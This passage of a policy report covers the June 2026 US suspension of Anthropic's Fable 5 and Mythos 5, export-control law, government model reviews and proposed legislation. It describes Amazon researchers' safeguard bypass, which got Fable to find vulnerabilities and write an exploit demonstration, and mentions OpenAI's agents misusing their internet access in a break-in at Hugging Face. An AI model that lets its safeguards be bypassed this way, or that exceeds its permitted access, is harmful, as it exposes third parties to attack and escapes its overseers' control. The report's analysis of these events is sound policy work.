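The order also addressed the shortage of people to check and repair flaws. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find and decide which patches come first. The order also told the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If the clearinghouse works, it could help defenders more than the 30-day preview, because open-source maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws to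 patch.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

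The researchers had gotten Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

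In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever they were. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if that person works in California. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality as requests came in, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

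### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability specific to Mythos-class models and had only got Fable to do routine defensive work that Fable's safety margin would normally block.

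Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, the vulnerability expert, broadly agreed after Anthropic showed her the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

The counterargument is that a bypass that uncovers easy flaws might also uncover hard ones. On 12 June, officials had one report about a model that had been on sale for three days, and they couldn't yet know what else the technique could uncover. That was a good reason to test the technique urgently, but a weaker reason to cut off every user before the testing was done, especially since Anthropic could show that weaker models gave the same results.

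### The government's explanation

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. It cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

David Sacks, a former AI czar who still advised the president, gave a fuller account on social media the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration acted reluctantly (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a White House official who anonymously told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours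 to work with us".

Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* described another worry about Chinese access to Mythos itself. Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access or how. Unauthorised access to Mythos would be much more serious than the Amazon finding, because Mythos has fewer filters to get past. But it would be a reason to secure Mythos's accounts, and wouldn't by itself explain why Fable had to go offline.

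In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the retrained safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a weakness, so the two accounts don't strictly conflict, but Anthropic's makes the order harder to justify on technical grounds.

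The published evidence better supports officials' other explanation, that they thought Anthropic had dismissed a warning about its most powerful model. That complaint about the company's behavior on Friday may have been fair, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous Fable was.

### Export law and a model on a server

The order was also legally unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, wasn't an export. A customer in Canada who sends Fable a question gets an answer without receiving the model.

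Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation the department cited is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

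The department could act so quickly because it sent a private letter to one company. Kessler said such letters don't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. The speed would be valuable during a real attack, but fewer people have a chance to point out a bad side effect, such as shutting down a model for Americans to keep it from foreigners.

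### The models return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026), but Anthropic described the newly approved group as small.

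Mythos, the less restricted model, came back before Fable. This order is understandable because the government could check Mythos's users by name, while Fable's safety depended on filters that officials no longer trusted.

On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Mythos was still available only to approved American organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating access for Glasswing's other members, including those abroad.

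By then, Anthropic had retrained Fable's classifier to block the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, this added very little security, because an attacker could get the same results from GPT‑5.5 or Kimi K2.7. The retrained classifier also raised more false alarms, which sent more programmers with harmless bugs to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's other commitments could matter more. It promised to give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, join the clearinghouse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Testing the safeguards before release is the most useful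 of these commitments, because officials could find a bypass while it is still easy to fix.

### How voluntary is the review?

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT‑5.6 while Fable was offline. It had been showing the model to the government for a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 only to a small group of partners. There were around 20 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

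OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners, which would give officials a much larger role. OpenAI complied but argued that this shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including defenders. For the two weeks before the general release on 9 July, the limit applied to the whole model, so even people who wanted it for ordinary programming had to wait.

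OpenAI's limit was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused such a request. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Anthropic order had created "a de-facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already warned that the voluntary reviews could become an expectation. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

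| Government measure | What it asks for | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Up to 30 days' early access to covered models | Yes |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | A licence before any foreigner uses Fable or Mythos | No, on pain of civil and criminal penalties |
| Request to OpenAI, June | A first release of GPT‑5.6 to vetted partners only | Formally yes |
| Review of Specialized Access | A joint review of each applicant | Anthropic calls it a collaboration and cites no legal duty |

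Outsiders can't judge the review process well because the government has kept its rules secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that went to Washington on 4 August to discuss the draft framework, which the White House did not plan to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The White House finalised the framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

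Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. But officials could still explain the procedure to developers, including which models they want to see, how long a review may take and how to contest a decision, without revealing anything about the questions.

### Reviewing the users

The government also kept a role in choosing users after the June dispute ended. It helps Anthropic review every new application for Specialized Access, the tier for authorised attacks on critical infrastructure. Officials may know that an applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service, which Anthropic would be unlikely to find in a company register. Anthropic mentions no such review for the lower tiers.

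Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part or whether that agency can veto an applicant. It does say that it is working with the government to widen eligibility in the US and internationally, which suggests that officials have some influence over which foreign organisations get in. A European grid operator that wanted the tier would therefore have to let a foreign government review work on its most sensitive systems. The operator can still apply for Defense Access, which covers most of what a defender needs.

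### Access for allied governments

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had only an offer of access to Mythos when the press reported in June that it and NATO had access. It first had to agree on conditions for secure access, including how much of EU systems Anthropic could see while European bodies used the model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

The talks took about three months. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing both models. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Three months is a large part of the head start, which Epoch AI and AISI measure at about half a year.

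OpenAI itself had approached the EU. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's discussions, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model and said that OpenAI was also contacting member states. He presented the offer as a way to protect Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

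Britain's AISI has tested many of these models before release, but it too depends on developers' cooperation. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time the company had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests.

The June suspension also showed allies that Washington can end their access overnight. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of depending on models that a government can pull from the world market. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready, ideally on its own machines.

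### Rules in the EU, the UK and China

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists offensive cyber capability among the risks to assess. Developers don't need a licence to release a model, but the Commission can order them to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market if the danger is serious enough. The Act doesn't entitle European defenders to a version reserved for vetted users if an American company chooses not to sell it to them.

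Britain has put more of its effort into testing. AISI's results have influenced how people judge these models, including OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical. But a developer can exclude AISI from testing a stronger model, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Since 2021, makers of software and network equipment in China have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to a government ministry within two days of learning of them. This can help coordinate repairs, but it also gives the state knowledge of flaws before most users can install a patch. The rule is one example of why Anthropic asks whether local law could force an applicant to hand something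 over. Z.ai and Moonshot have already published the parameters of models close to Mythos in cyber ability, and China cannot recall those copies by setting standards later.

### Proposals in Washington

Members of both parties have criticised the Commerce Department's approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

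The Remote Access Security Act would settle the legal question behind the June order by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology, including AI models that foreigners reach over the internet. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department doesn't have this power yet. The objection is that the power could also affect any American company with a cloud-based security tool and foreign customers or staff. Much would depend on how precisely the department defined the models it regulated.

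Anthropic argued on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws.

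Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The court test protects against another order like the one in June, which would probably have failed the test if Anthropic's account of the Amazon findings is correct. But the test could be too slow and too strict for a cyber-capable model. The harm from such a model may build up through thousands of ordinary break-ins, none of them catastrophic, and attackers may have used the model for weeks before a judge sees convincing evidence. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

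In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further than the leaked bill. It proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and government power to block dangerous training as well as releases. On-site evaluators might have noticed OpenAI's agents misusing their internet connection weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The power to block only releases would not have helped, because the main model in that break-in was never meant for sale.

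According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than start-ups can. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the duties only to models above a certain level of cyber ability, but it would then have to publish a threshold, which the White House has so far avoided doing.

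None of these plans controls a foreign model that people have already downloaded. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They worry that companies are coming to rely on models that might be hard to remove later.

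A ban on Chinese models would bind cyber defenders but leave attackers free to use them. Hugging Face investigated its break-in with GLM‑5.2 because American models' filters had blocked the work. If a power company couldn't use a Chinese model in the same situation, it would need a good enough American open model or prior approval from Anthropic or OpenAI. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best American open model was about six months behind the leading closed models, and the best Chinese one about three. The chairs' second recommendation would therefore have to succeed before the first became easy to follow.
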